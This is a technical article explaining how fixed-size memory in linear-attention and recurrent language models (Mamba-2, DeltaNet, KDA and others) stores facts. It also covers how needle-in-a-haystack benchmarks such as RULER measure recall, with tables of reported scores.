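# Needle-in-a-haystack tests of fixed-size memory in recurrent and linear-attention language models

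## How a fixed-size state stores what a model has read

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it, so it needs some record of the earlier text. The Transformer, the standard design for large language models, keeps a separate entry for every past token, so its record grows with the text. Recurrent language models, including the family known as linear attention, instead keep a fixed-size state, which is a block of numbers they update with each new token. When such a model reaches page three hundred, it can use a detail from page one only if the state still holds that detail.

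Needle-in-a-haystack tests check whether a model's fixed-size state retains a fact. A tester hides the fact (the needle) in a long stretch of irrelevant text (the haystack) and then asks the model for it. Scores often fall sharply at particular lengths. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Mamba-2, a widely studied recurrent model, with a five-digit number as the needle. All but the smallest version recalled the number almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens, but poorly or not at all beyond 16,000. Researchers disagree about the cause. The state may have run out of room, the formula that updates it may have erased the fact, or training may have left the model unable to use the room it has. All three explanations depend on how a token enters the state and how the model reads it back, which a few lines of algebra can describe.

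### What softmax attention keeps

In a Transformer, attention layers pass information between tokens. Each attention layer represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The standard names for these are the key k, the value v and the query q (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). The key is a label, the value is the content stored under that label, and the layer uses the current token's query to search the labels.

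To produce its output at token t, the layer takes the dot product of the current query with every key so far. The dot product is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal). The softmax function then sharpens these scores and scales them to sum to one, and the output is the average of all past values with the scores as weights:

oₜ = Σ aₜ,ᵢ vᵢ, where aₜ,ᵢ = exp(kᵢᵀqₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼᵀqₜ)

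A layer runs several copies of this process in parallel, each on a separate slice of the vectors. Each copy is called a head and has its own keys, values and queries.

Because the exponential is so steep, one well-matched key can take nearly all the weight, and the output is then close to an exact copy of that token's value. This works well for retrieving single facts. But the model has to keep the keys and values of all past tokens in memory, in the key-value cache, and go through all of them for every new query. The work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the total work grows with the square of the length.

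### Linear attention: one matrix for everything

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed how to avoid this. The simplest version of the idea, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, spelled out, just drops the softmax. The output becomes Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ), and the rules of matrix multiplication allow the brackets to move: (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ. The sum in brackets no longer involves the query. The model can therefore keep a running total and throw the individual keys and values away:

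Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here Sₜ is the state of one head after t tokens, a matrix with one row for each dimension of the value and one column for each dimension of the key. It starts at zero. The product vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix of the same shape, containing the product of each number in vₜ with each number in kₜ. Katharopoulos and colleagues also applied a function to the keys and queries in place of the softmax, and normalized the output using a running total of the keys. The short form above omits both steps, as does *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) when it compares models.

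For example, suppose a text lists codes for cities, and a head has two-dimensional keys and values. Paris has the key (1, 0) and the code 47, which the head represents as the value (4, 7). Oslo has the key (0, 1) and the code 92, so its value is (9, 2). After both writes, the state is a matrix with rows (4, 9) and (7, 2). The left column is the Paris code and the right column is the Oslo code. Reading with the query (1, 0) multiplies the left column by one and the right column by zero, which returns the Paris value (4, 7) exactly.

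Now the text adds Rome, with code 55. In two dimensions, no third direction is at right angles to the other two, so the key for Rome must overlap with at least one of the other keys. If its key is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one like the others, adding Rome changes the rows of the state to (7, 13) and (10, 6). The query for Paris now returns (7, 10) instead of (4, 7). The excess is (3, 3), which is the Rome value times 0.6, the dot product of the Paris and Rome keys. The query for Oslo returns (13, 6) instead of (9, 2). Rome has the largest error, returning (14.6, 10.8) instead of (5, 5), because its key overlaps with both of the others.

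This error is interference, and it has a general form. If all keys have length one, reading with the key of fact j gives

Sₜkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢᵀkⱼ)vᵢ, summed over every i other than j.

The first term, vⱼ, is the stored fact, and the remaining terms are interference from everything else in the state. Chen and colleagues split a read from Mamba-2 in the same way and point out that a network's later layers can tolerate a small error, so an inexact read need not produce a wrong answer. But the error can grow with the number of terms, because the number of mutually orthogonal keys cannot exceed the number of dimensions each key has. This is the basis of the capacity limit that Schlag and colleagues derived. Filler text also adds terms to the state. Song (2026) observes in *SWGDN* that many tokens in ordinary language yield keys and values with little information, and that writing these into the state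 can still disturb the associations already there.

### Decay, gates and the delta rule

Plain linear attention cannot remove anything from its state matrix. Most later designs keep the matrix but change the update rule, the formula that computes the new state from the old state and a new token.

One change is to multiply the old state by a number below one at each token, so that older content fades. This is called decay. RetNet (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Retentive Network*) gives each head a constant decay γ. In the paper's language-modelling runs, γ ranged from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, so content loses half its strength after about 22 tokens in the fastest-decaying head and about 355 in the slowest, regardless of the text.

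Other models compute the decay from the current token, and a decay computed this way is called a gate. In principle, training can produce gates near one while a fact still matters and near zero when the subject changes. A head-wise gate is a single number for the whole head, whereas a channel-wise gate has a separate number for each key dimension, which is a column of the state. In the state that held only Paris and Oslo, a head-wise gate of 0.5 halves both codes, while a channel-wise gate of (1, 0.5) leaves Paris intact and halves Oslo. Real keys rarely line up this neatly with single columns, so the separation in a trained model is rougher.

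The delta rule is a different kind of change, an old error-correcting procedure that Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention. Before writing, the layer reads out what the state already returns under the new key, Sₜ₋₁kₜ. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength βₜ between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

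With a key of length one and βₜ = 1, the state returns exactly vₜ for kₜ after the update. If the state holds only Paris and Oslo and the text then corrects the Paris code from 47 to 11, plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one and returns (5, 8) for Paris. The delta rule returns (1, 1) and leaves Oslo unchanged. If the text instead adds Rome, whose key overlaps with the other two, the delta rule stores Rome exactly but distorts the older facts, so Paris reads as (1.24, 6.52) and Oslo as (5.32, 1.36).

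Yang and colleagues describe the delta rule as one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Skₜ − vₜ‖², with step size βₜ. The additive rule corresponds to a cruder objective, which is to increase the dot product of Skₜ and vₜ, so the rule keeps adding to the state even when the state already returns the right value.

The table gives the main update rules in one notation. The state Sₜ is a value-by-key matrix, and the output is always oₜ = Sₜqₜ. I is the identity matrix, and Diag(αₜ) is the diagonal matrix of channel-wise gates.

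| Model | Update rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Each token adds its key-value product, and nothing ever leaves. |
| RetNet | Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | The old state fades at a constant rate for each head, then the new product goes in. |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | One gate per head sets how far the old state fades at this token. |
| mLSTM | Sₜ = fₜSₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ | One gate per head fades the old state, and another sets how strongly the new product enters. |
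| Gated Linear Attention (GLA) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ | Each key dimension fades at its own rate. |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | The update removes what the state holds under the current key and writes the new value there; nothing else fades. |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | One gate per head fades the whole state, and the delta rule corrects what remains. |
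| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | Each key dimension fades at its own rate, and the delta rule corrects what remains. |

The DeltaNet row is the delta rule above, multiplied out. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) shows that the delta-rule models form a nested family. KDA with equal gates in all its channels is Gated DeltaNet, and Gated DeltaNet with its gate held at one is DeltaNet. The paper also covers Gated DeltaNet-2, which extends KDA by splitting βₜ into separate channel-wise gates for erasing and writing.

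The Mamba-2 row does not show that the decay and the write are linked. According to Chen and colleagues, a single quantity computed from the token sets both the decay and the strength of the write, so within a given head a token that is written more strongly also fades the old content more. The mLSTM, the matrix-state layer of the xLSTM architecture, has separate gates for decay and writing. Several of the original papers, including the RetNet paper, write the state transposed relative to the form used here, which puts Diag(αₜ) on the left of S in the channel-wise rules.

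### Counting the numbers in a state

None of these changes to the update rule enlarges the matrix. The state of one head holds as many numbers as the key dimension times the value dimension, and the model's total is that product times the number of heads per layer and the number of layers. Song trained KDA models of about 340 million parameters with 18 layers, each with 16 heads of dimension 64. Their state holds 4,096 numbers per head, 65,536 per layer and roughly 1.2 million in the whole model.

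Mamba-2 has a larger state for its width d, the length of the vector that represents a token. In the standard settings given by Chen and colleagues, each head has a state of 64 by 128 numbers and each layer has 2d/64 heads, which makes 256d numbers per layer, or 524,288 at a width of 2,048. A Transformer layer of the same width caches a key and a value of d numbers each, or 2d per token, so the Mamba-2 layer's state is the same size as a Transformer layer's cache of 128 tokens. The Transformer layer's cache is larger from token 129 onward, and by token 8,192 it is 64 times as large.

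Across a whole model, Mamba-2's state is as large as a Transformer's cache of about 256 tokens, because Mamba-2 usually has about twice as many layers as a Transformer of similar size has attention layers. Chen and colleagues put the complete state of the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 at 19.3 million numbers. RetNet has fewer but bigger heads, with 256 dimensions for keys and 512 for values. A RetNet layer of width 2,048 has eight heads, and its state holds about 1.05 million numbers, twice as many as a Mamba-2 layer of the same width.

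These counts measure storage and are by themselves a poor guide to how many facts fit. A state the size of a 128-token cache holds a blend of everything since the beginning, faded and corrected according to the update rule, rather than the last 128 tokens. The precision of each number also matters. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) treats the capacity of a recurrent layer as depending on how many numbers it has and how many bits each one takes. It counts d² + d numbers for a head of dimension d, where the extra d is the running total of keys that the original linear attention divides by. Many recurrent models also apply a short convolution, a weighted mix of the last four or so tokens, before the update, and this needs a small store of its own.

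### Constant cost and the worry about recall

A fixed-size state is attractive because a model needs the same compute and memory to process the millionth token as the thousandth. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than with a standard Transformer on very long sequences. In a more ordinary setting, Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter RetNet with an 8,000-token input decoded 8.4 times as fast as a Transformer with a key-value cache and used 70% less memory.

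Large models now use such layers, mostly in hybrids that also contain softmax-attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA in a hybrid that needs up to 75% less cache than its softmax counterpart and generates text up to six times as fast at a context of one million tokens. The hybrid's successor, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 69 of its 93 layers are KDA layers. The November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69 (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) likewise has three KDA layers for every layer of full attention.

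Recall is an obvious concern because, at one million tokens, a Mamba-2 layer still has only the storage of a 128-token cache, nearly 8,000 times less than a Transformer layer of the same width would have accumulated. Retrieval is also easier for the Transformer because it keeps the needle's key and value unchanged, and a question at the end of the text can attend to them directly. A purely recurrent model adds the needle to its state before reading the question that makes it important, and every later haystack token updates the same matrix. Zhang and colleagues kept some full-attention layers in Kimi Linear because they regard retrieval over long contexts as the main bottleneck of purely linear attention.

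## How needle tests are built and scored

Needle tests score a model's recall, but the meaning of a score depends on the text around the needle, the wording of the question and the rule for marking an answer right. Testers have made different choices on all three.

### From the pass key to RULER

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, tested whether a Transformer could find a detail in a text far longer than those it had trained on. They hid a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, at a random point in a text that otherwise repeats five short sentences, starting with "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The prompt opens with a notice that important information is hidden in irrelevant text, and it ends with "The pass key is" for the model to complete. An answer was correct if the first whole number in the next 100 generated tokens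 was the pass key. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model found the key in texts slightly longer than its training length of 2,048 tokens but failed completely on longer ones. They tested 50 keys at each length, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The test's usual name comes from *Needle In A Haystack*, a code repository Greg Kamradt published in November 2023. The tester repeats the test at many depths and lengths, according to the repository's instructions (reprinted on Loom-Scope's documentation page *NIAH*). Depth is the needle's position as a share of the document, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. Kamradt's needle was a sentence about San Francisco, and his haystack was a set of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The results form a grid of depth against length. The slide *LLM Context Length Testing* shows the grid for GPT-4 with a 128,000-token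 window, in which many cells are at 100% and a few are at 0%.

In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) expanded the single needle test into a set of tasks with adjustable settings. They had found the original test too easy for Transformers, because nearly all the models they compared scored close to 100% on it within the context lengths their developers claimed. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tasks, and the other five involve tracing variables, counting words and answering questions about documents.

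### RULER's needle tasks

A RULER needle links a key to a value in a fixed sentence. The key is usually an adjective and a noun joined together. The value is a seven-digit number or a UUID, a string of 32 hexadecimal characters that computers use as a label. A shortened S-NIAH-2 prompt looks like this, with an invented key, number and essay:

> The text below contains some special magic numbers. Memorize them, because a question about them comes at the end.
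>
> … which is why small companies often notice a change in taste before large ones do. One of the special magic numbers for quiet-harbor is: 4827163. Nobody plans to spend ten years on the wrong problem …
>
> What is the special magic number for quiet-harbor mentioned in the provided text? The special magic number for quiet-harbor mentioned in the provided text is

Hsieh and colleagues supply the opening words of the answer so that the model doesn't refuse or start explaining itself. The model then has to continue with 4827163.

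| Task | Key and value | Haystack | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH-1 | Word, number | Five filler sentences, repeated | The only number |
| S-NIAH-2 | Word, number | Essays | The only number |
| S-NIAH-3 | Word, UUID | Essays | The only UUID |
| MK-NIAH-1 | Word, number | Essays with four needles | The number for one key |
| MK-NIAH-2 | Word, number | Nothing but needles | The number for one key |
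| MK-NIAH-3 | UUID, UUID | Nothing but needles | The UUID for one key |
| Multi-value | One word, four numbers | Essays | All four numbers |
| Multi-query | Four words, four numbers | Essays | All four numbers |

The tester chooses a length in tokens, and the program sizes the haystack to match, using the tested model's own tokenizer to count. Hsieh and colleagues used lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with 500 prompts at each, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about four points. According to the notes to the *RULER* code, they picked tasks on which most models did well at up to 4,000 tokens, so that a decline would be visible as the text grew. That reasoning suits the large Transformers they had in mind better than small recurrent models, some of which already fail at 2,000 tokens.

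RULER reports one score for each length and does not break it down by depth. Depth matters for a recurrent model because it determines how many times the model updates its memory after reading the needle. In a text of 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 updates follow a needle at 25% depth and about 1,000 follow one at 75%. Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, varied the depth for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, at its training length of 2,048 tokens. The model scored 59% with the needle at the very start, 66% at the very end, and between 31% and 40% at the depths in between. The average of 43% is below the scores at both ends and above all the scores in between. Simple fading cannot explain this pattern, because the model scored higher on the oldest needle, at the start, than on those in the middle.

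Scoring rules also vary. RULER's program marks an answer correct if the target string appears anywhere in the output, and for tasks with several values it gives credit for the share the model returned. The passkey rule is stricter in one respect, because a wrong number before the right one makes the answer wrong. Under either rule, a value with a single wrong digit gets no credit.

### What each setting demands of the state

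The S-NIAH-1 haystack repeats the same five sentences. They take roughly 24 tokens, so in a 4,096-token prompt the model reads them about 170 times, and its state has to retain the needle through all of those updates. The test mainly measures retention, and it is much easier under some update rules than others. Plain linear attention adds the same products to the state with every repetition, whereas the delta rule writes almost nothing once the filler is stored.

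*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports this difference in models of about 340 million parameters, trained on the same data at a length of 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA scored at least 87% on S-NIAH-1 at every length from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens and with every prompt. GLA, which has gates but no delta rule, scored 10% at 2,000 tokens and 0% at 8,000 with the standard prompt.

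Essay haystacks keep introducing new material, and every token writes its own product into the state, so the model has to filter as well as retain. It can do this by writing the essay weakly or by keeping it apart from the needle. Huang used one question template and changed only the haystack and the type of value. At 4,096 tokens, twice its training length, Mamba-2 returned the number in 57% to 80% of cases when the haystack was repeated filler, and in none when it was essays. Length alone cannot explain the failure, since it was the same with both haystacks.

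The UUID in S-NIAH-3 tests whether a model can store a long string with no pattern. If each character is a token, the state has to hold about 32 links from one character to the next. There are only 16 possible characters, so each occurs twice on average, and the model has to distinguish an "a" followed by "3" from an "a" followed by "9". It can do this only if the key for each link reflects the preceding characters as well as the current one.

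It is less clear how much harder the task becomes when UUIDs replace numbers. Huang's Mamba-2 did almost as well on UUIDs as on numbers at 1,024 tokens (71% to 81%, against 74% to 86%). The KDA model that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested fell from 98% on numbers to 38% on UUIDs at 2,000 tokens, with the same prompt format for both. Mamba-2 had about eight times as many parameters as the KDA model and a shorter text, and either difference could account for part of the disagreement.

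Extra needles test whether stored items interfere with one another. In MK-NIAH-1, the four needle sentences are identical except for the key word and the number, and every number follows the same "is:". A layer that stores each number under the tokens just before it will produce four similar key vectors, so a query for one number will partly read out the others. At 4,000 tokens with the standard prompt, KDA gave the right number in 21% of cases, which is no better than picking one of the four numbers at random. The softmax model that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained for comparison scored 58%. When the haystack contained only needles, the recurrent models gave almost no correct answers, while the softmax model scored up to 99% on MK-NIAH-2 with the most favorable prompt.

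The multi-value and multi-query tasks are less useful for measuring memory in models of this size. Every model, including the softmax model, scored 36% or lower. A model that returns one correct value out of four and then stops would score 25%, so these scores may largely reflect a tendency to give only one answer.

### The needle is tiny and the question comes last

A seven-digit number carries about 23 bits of information, because log₂ 10⁷ ≈ 23.3. A pass key below 50,000 carries about 16 bits. A UUID has 32 characters with at most four bits each, so it carries at most 128 bits.

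The models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained have a state of 131,072 numbers per layer, or about 2.6 million across their 20 layers. At 16 bits per number, one layer has 2.1 million bits of raw storage, enough for 16,384 UUIDs. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a 4,096-token haystack carries at most about 61,000 bits, or 3% of one layer's storage.

Interference keeps a state's usable capacity well below its raw storage, so this comparison does not show that the text would fit. But it does rule out the needle's own size as the reason for a failed test, so if the state runs out of room, it is because the rest of the text has filled it.

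A recurrent model has to process the text before it knows which details matter, so it has to keep whatever might come up later. Mohtashami and Jaggi argued that compressed memories in general are likely to lose some details, especially if the topic changes, because the model decides what to keep before it sees the later tokens.

The standard prompts reduce this difficulty because they begin with an instruction to memorize a number that will appear later. In principle, a model could use this instruction to store the needle strongly in memory and the essay weakly. A small model trained only to continue web text may not be able to do so. When every line of the haystack is a needle, the instruction does not help, because it does not specify which key the question will be about.

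### MQAR and the phonebook task

Two other recall tests often appear beside needle tests. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) removes natural language altogether. Each sequence begins with a list of random key-value pairs, one token for each key and one for each value. A filler token occupies the rest, except at some positions where a key from the list appears again and the model must give its value. With letters as keys, digits as values and 0 as filler, a short sequence could be

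b 8 t 5 k 3 0 0 t 0 0 b

The correct outputs are 5 after the second t and 8 after the second b. Lindqvist and Orvieto used 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, so each value carries 12 bits. They made each sequence six times as long as its number of pairs and trained every model on the task itself.

MQAR measures capacity better than a needle test because the tester controls exactly how many facts the state has to hold, each answer is a single token, and a model that has trained on the task won't fail just because the question is unfamiliar. However, the result shows what a state and its update rule can learn to hold when recall is the only goal, not what a language model holds after ordinary training. Hsieh and colleagues describe RULER's multi-query task as the same setup, but in practice RULER tests language models that have not trained on the task, uses English, and requires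 a list of longer values as the answer.

The phonebook task lies between MQAR and the needle tests. The model reads a list of names and phone numbers, then must give one person's number. The question could be about any entry, so there is no irrelevant text to filter out, and the task resembles MK-NIAH-2 with more natural content. It gives a better estimate of how many facts a language model can hold at once than a single needle does. But the number of facts grows with the length of the text, so a drop in the score could come from either, whereas single-needle tests lengthen the text without adding planted facts. In some versions of the phonebook task, the name comes before the list, which lets a model discard the other entries as it reads.

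### Prompt wording, exact match and tokens

The clearest evidence of how prompts affect scores comes from Lindqvist and Orvieto's results for the KDA model. They used the three single-needle RULER tasks and added a fourth with a two-word value. Averaged over these tasks and over lengths of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, KDA produced the complete answer in 37.2% of cases with the standard prompt. Adding a colon to the end of the prompt raised this to 45.9%. An exact prefix, which repeats the wording just before the value in the haystack, raised it to 53.1%. The model and its state size were the same throughout.

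One colon probably matters because the number follows "is:" in the haystack, while the standard prompt ends in "is". These layers compute the query from the last four tokens, so a closer match in wording gives a query closer to the key under which the layer stored the number.

The same happens outside needle tests. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents from TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset, with random words so that the models could not answer from general knowledge. KDA returned the replacement 14.4% of the time when the prompt restated the question, and 60.3% when it gave the four words before the answer. The softmax model's rate rose from 16.4% to 73.8%. So in many cases where KDA failed on the original question, its state still held the answer.

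Changing the scoring has an even larger effect. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step and counts how many tokens the model predicts correctly. With the colon prompt, KDA got an average of 91.9% of tokens right this way on the three tasks other than the two-word task. It gave the complete answer in about 60% of cases on the same tasks with the same prompt, which is a closer comparison than the 45.9%.

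The table shows the scores at 4,000 tokens, just under the training length. The first three score columns give the percentage of complete answers, and the last gives the percentage of correct tokens.

| Task | Model | Standard | Colon | Exact prefix | Teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH-1 | KDA | 99 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| S-NIAH-1 | Softmax | 85 | 89 | 93 | 98 |
| S-NIAH-2 | KDA | 55 | 93 | 97 | 93 |
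| S-NIAH-2 | Softmax | 98 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| S-NIAH-3 | KDA | 4 | 5 | 21 | 91 |
| S-NIAH-3 | Softmax | 19 | 25 | 57 | 96 |
| Two-word value | KDA | 1 | 1 | 17 | 73 |
| Two-word value | Softmax | 55 | 64 | 88 | 92 |

On S-NIAH-2, KDA looks far worse than softmax attention when both get the standard prompt, but about equal when both get the exact prefix. On S-NIAH-3, where the answer is a UUID, even the softmax model with its full cache wrote the whole UUID in only 19% of cases with the standard prompt. A low score on S-NIAH-3 is therefore weak evidence about a fixed-size state unless a softmax model with the same training does much better.

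Exact match is especially hard on long values because every token must be right. If a UUID takes 32 tokens and the model gets each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 5% of UUIDs, which is KDA's score with the colon prompt. At 2,000 tokens of text, KDA's token accuracy was 97%, and the same calculation gives 38%, which also matches the measured score. A small loss of precision in what the state returns can therefore lower the exact-match score so much that the memory seems to have failed.

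Teacher forcing has the opposite fault. It can overstate recall, because a random guess at a digit is right one time in ten and every correct digit the tester supplies is a cue for the next. With repeated filler at 8,000 tokens, GLA got 42% of tokens right but completed only 2% of the numbers. The cues can help a lot. On MK-NIAH-1 at 4,000 tokens, KDA got 88% of tokens right under teacher forcing, although it chose the right number only about a quarter of the time. This would fit a model that has stored all four numbers but cannot tell which belongs to the key. Such a model would guess the first digit and, once given the correct one, could complete the number.

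The prompt can make scores collapse at a single length. With the standard prompt, one KDA model that had extra recall training throughout scored 99% on S-NIAH-2 at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. The exact prefix raised the score at 4,000 tokens to 99%. The number was evidently still in the state at that length, but the model often failed to retrieve it with the standard prompt.

Tokenization affects both the length of the text and the difficulty of the answer. Loom-Scope's *NThread*, a page on the Needle Threading benchmark, reports that long-context models tokenize text very differently, especially numbers and UUIDs. A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits turns 4827163 into seven tokens, while one that groups up to three digits turns it into three. The first model therefore has to store and retrieve seven links between tokens and the second only three, although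 the number carries the same 23 bits. Because RULER measures length in each model's own tokens, two models tested at "4,000 tokens" may have read different amounts of essay text.

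## Where recall collapses in seven architectures tested alike

Prompts, tokenizers and training data all affect needle scores, so a fair comparison of update rules has to hold them fixed. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) came close to this in *Empirical Evaluation of Knowledge Distillation from Transformers to Subquadratic Language Models* by converting the same Transformer into several recurrent models with different update rules and giving them all the same tests. The needle scores below come from the revised version of the paper, *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, which covers seven architectures.

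### One teacher and seven students

The Transformer was SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens and extended its context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens near the end of training, according to *SmolLM2* (2025). Haller and colleagues replaced its softmax attention with recurrent layers, kept the rest of the network, and trained each converted model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher), a method called distillation. Each student trained on 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the teacher's total.

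Distillation followed the three stages of an earlier method called MOHAWK. The weights that an attention layer gives to past values form a matrix for the whole text, and a recurrent layer has an equivalent matrix. The first stage, matrix mixing, trained the student's matrices to approximate the teacher's. The second, hidden-state alignment, trained each layer to produce the same output vectors as the matching layer of the teacher. In the last stage, the whole student learned to predict the next token, with a penalty for assigning different probabilities from the teacher's.

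The same recipe doesn't suit every student. In the first version of the paper, which used students of about 360 million parameters, adding the two alignment stages raised xLSTM's average on six standard benchmarks from 49.5 to 51.1 but lowered DeltaNet's from 49.3 to 47.5. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) also note in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* that distilled models often fall short of their teachers. A low score can therefore come from a poor conversion as well as from a poor memory. The seven students have similar parameter counts, but their states may differ in size.

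### The scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on S-NIAH-1, which tests whether a model can retrieve a number hidden in repeated filler. The xLSTM student uses the mLSTM update rule, and KDA is labeled "Kimi" in the paper.

| Student | 512 tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.4 | 97.8 | 81.8 | 29.8 |
| xLSTM | 95.8 | 78.0 | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| DeltaNet | 98.8 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
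| KDA | 33.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| GLA | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RetNet | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Linear attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With essays as the haystack (S-NIAH-2), Gated DeltaNet, xLSTM and DeltaNet all scored about 99% at 512 tokens. By 4,000 tokens they had dropped to 15.6%, 8.6% and zero, respectively. Every student did poorly on UUIDs (S-NIAH-3), even in the shortest texts. There, Gated DeltaNet scored 16.4%, xLSTM 6.2% and DeltaNet 1.8%. The other four never returned a complete UUID.

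After instruction tuning, the teacher scored 100% on S-NIAH-1 at every length and 95% on S-NIAH-3 at 4,000 tokens, so the low UUID scores can't be explained by the test being too hard for any model of this size. But exact match exaggerates the loss, as it does with any long value. If each UUID is 32 independent tokens, Gated DeltaNet's 16.4% corresponds to about 94% of tokens right, and its 3.2% at a length of 1,000 tokens corresponds to about 90%.

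Poor UUID recall also occurs without distillation. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reports that a Gated DeltaNet with 340 million parameters, tested within its training length, recalled 99.6% of words, 38.4% of numbers and 0.4% of UUIDs at 1,000 tokens. A softmax model scored at least 93% on each task.

Haller and colleagues suggest that the fixed-size state becomes "saturated" or "noisy" as it takes in more text, and so loses the precision that recall needs. They think the gated delta rule resists this best because its updates are more targeted. They also conclude that head-wise gates control memory better than channel-wise ones. However, they measured only the models' answers, and they list the lack of analysis of internal dynamics, such as gating, as a limitation. Saturation is their interpretation of the scores, and several rows of the table don't fit it well.

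### Students that were weak from the start

Linear attention scored zero at 512 tokens on all three tasks, even after instruction tuning, so its recall could not fall further at longer lengths. It was also a poor language model in general, recovering only 70% of its teacher's average on standard benchmarks at the 360-million-parameter scale, compared with 87% for Gated DeltaNet.

RetNet's score had already fallen to 10.4% at 512 tokens, and fading alone can't account for that. If the student kept the original RetNet's decay rates, a needle 256 tokens back would still have about 61% of its strength in the slowest-fading head. At 2,048 tokens back, only about 2% would remain, so fading is a much better explanation for the score of zero at 4,000 tokens.

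GLA was similarly weak, but its update rule can support better recall than this. In *Don't Read Everything* (2026), recall on S-NIAH-1 collapses only past 1,000 tokens for a GLA model with 500 million parameters.

KDA's results are the hardest to take at face value. Gated DeltaNet is a special case of KDA, so a KDA layer can in principle do whatever a Gated DeltaNet layer with the same dimensions can. KDA's score of 33.4% at 512 tokens, against 99.4% for Gated DeltaNet, therefore points to a problem in training. The standard benchmarks also point to training. After 3 billion tokens of distillation at the smallest scale, about 140 million parameters, KDA recovered 90.2% of its teacher's average and Gated DeltaNet 88.5%. At 1.7 billion parameters, KDA recovered 82.0% and Gated DeltaNet 94.2%. Other researchers also had trouble when they tried to convert Qwen3 models to KDA with a method called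 HALO; *Stuck on "A"* (2026) reports that the gradients grew without limit even at lower learning rates.

These weak students also did better with essays than with repeated filler. At 512 tokens, KDA scored 91.8% with essays and 33.4% with filler, GLA 50.0% and 10.6%, and RetNet 30.2% and 10.4%. This is the reverse of what Huang found with Mamba-2. A likely reason for GLA and RetNet, which lack the delta rule, is that the filler builds up as it repeats about 20 times in 512 tokens. KDA has the delta rule, so its gap needs another explanation, perhaps that web text seldom repeats five sentences 20 times and the student never learned to handle such input.

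### DeltaNet's drop to zero

DeltaNet's score fell from 96.2% to zero when the text doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Gradual forgetting as more text follows the needle can't explain this drop. The test places the needle at a random depth, so in about half of the 2,000-token prompts it lies in the last 1,000 tokens, followed by no more text than in the shorter prompts. If only the text after the needle mattered, DeltaNet would still have scored about 48%.

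The total length must matter as well. It seems more likely that the layer stopped working properly on long inputs, or at least on long repetitive ones, than that the state was already full when the needle arrived. If the state had been full, essays should have been at least as damaging as filler, since they contain far more distinct material, but DeltaNet still scored 24.6% with essays at the same length.

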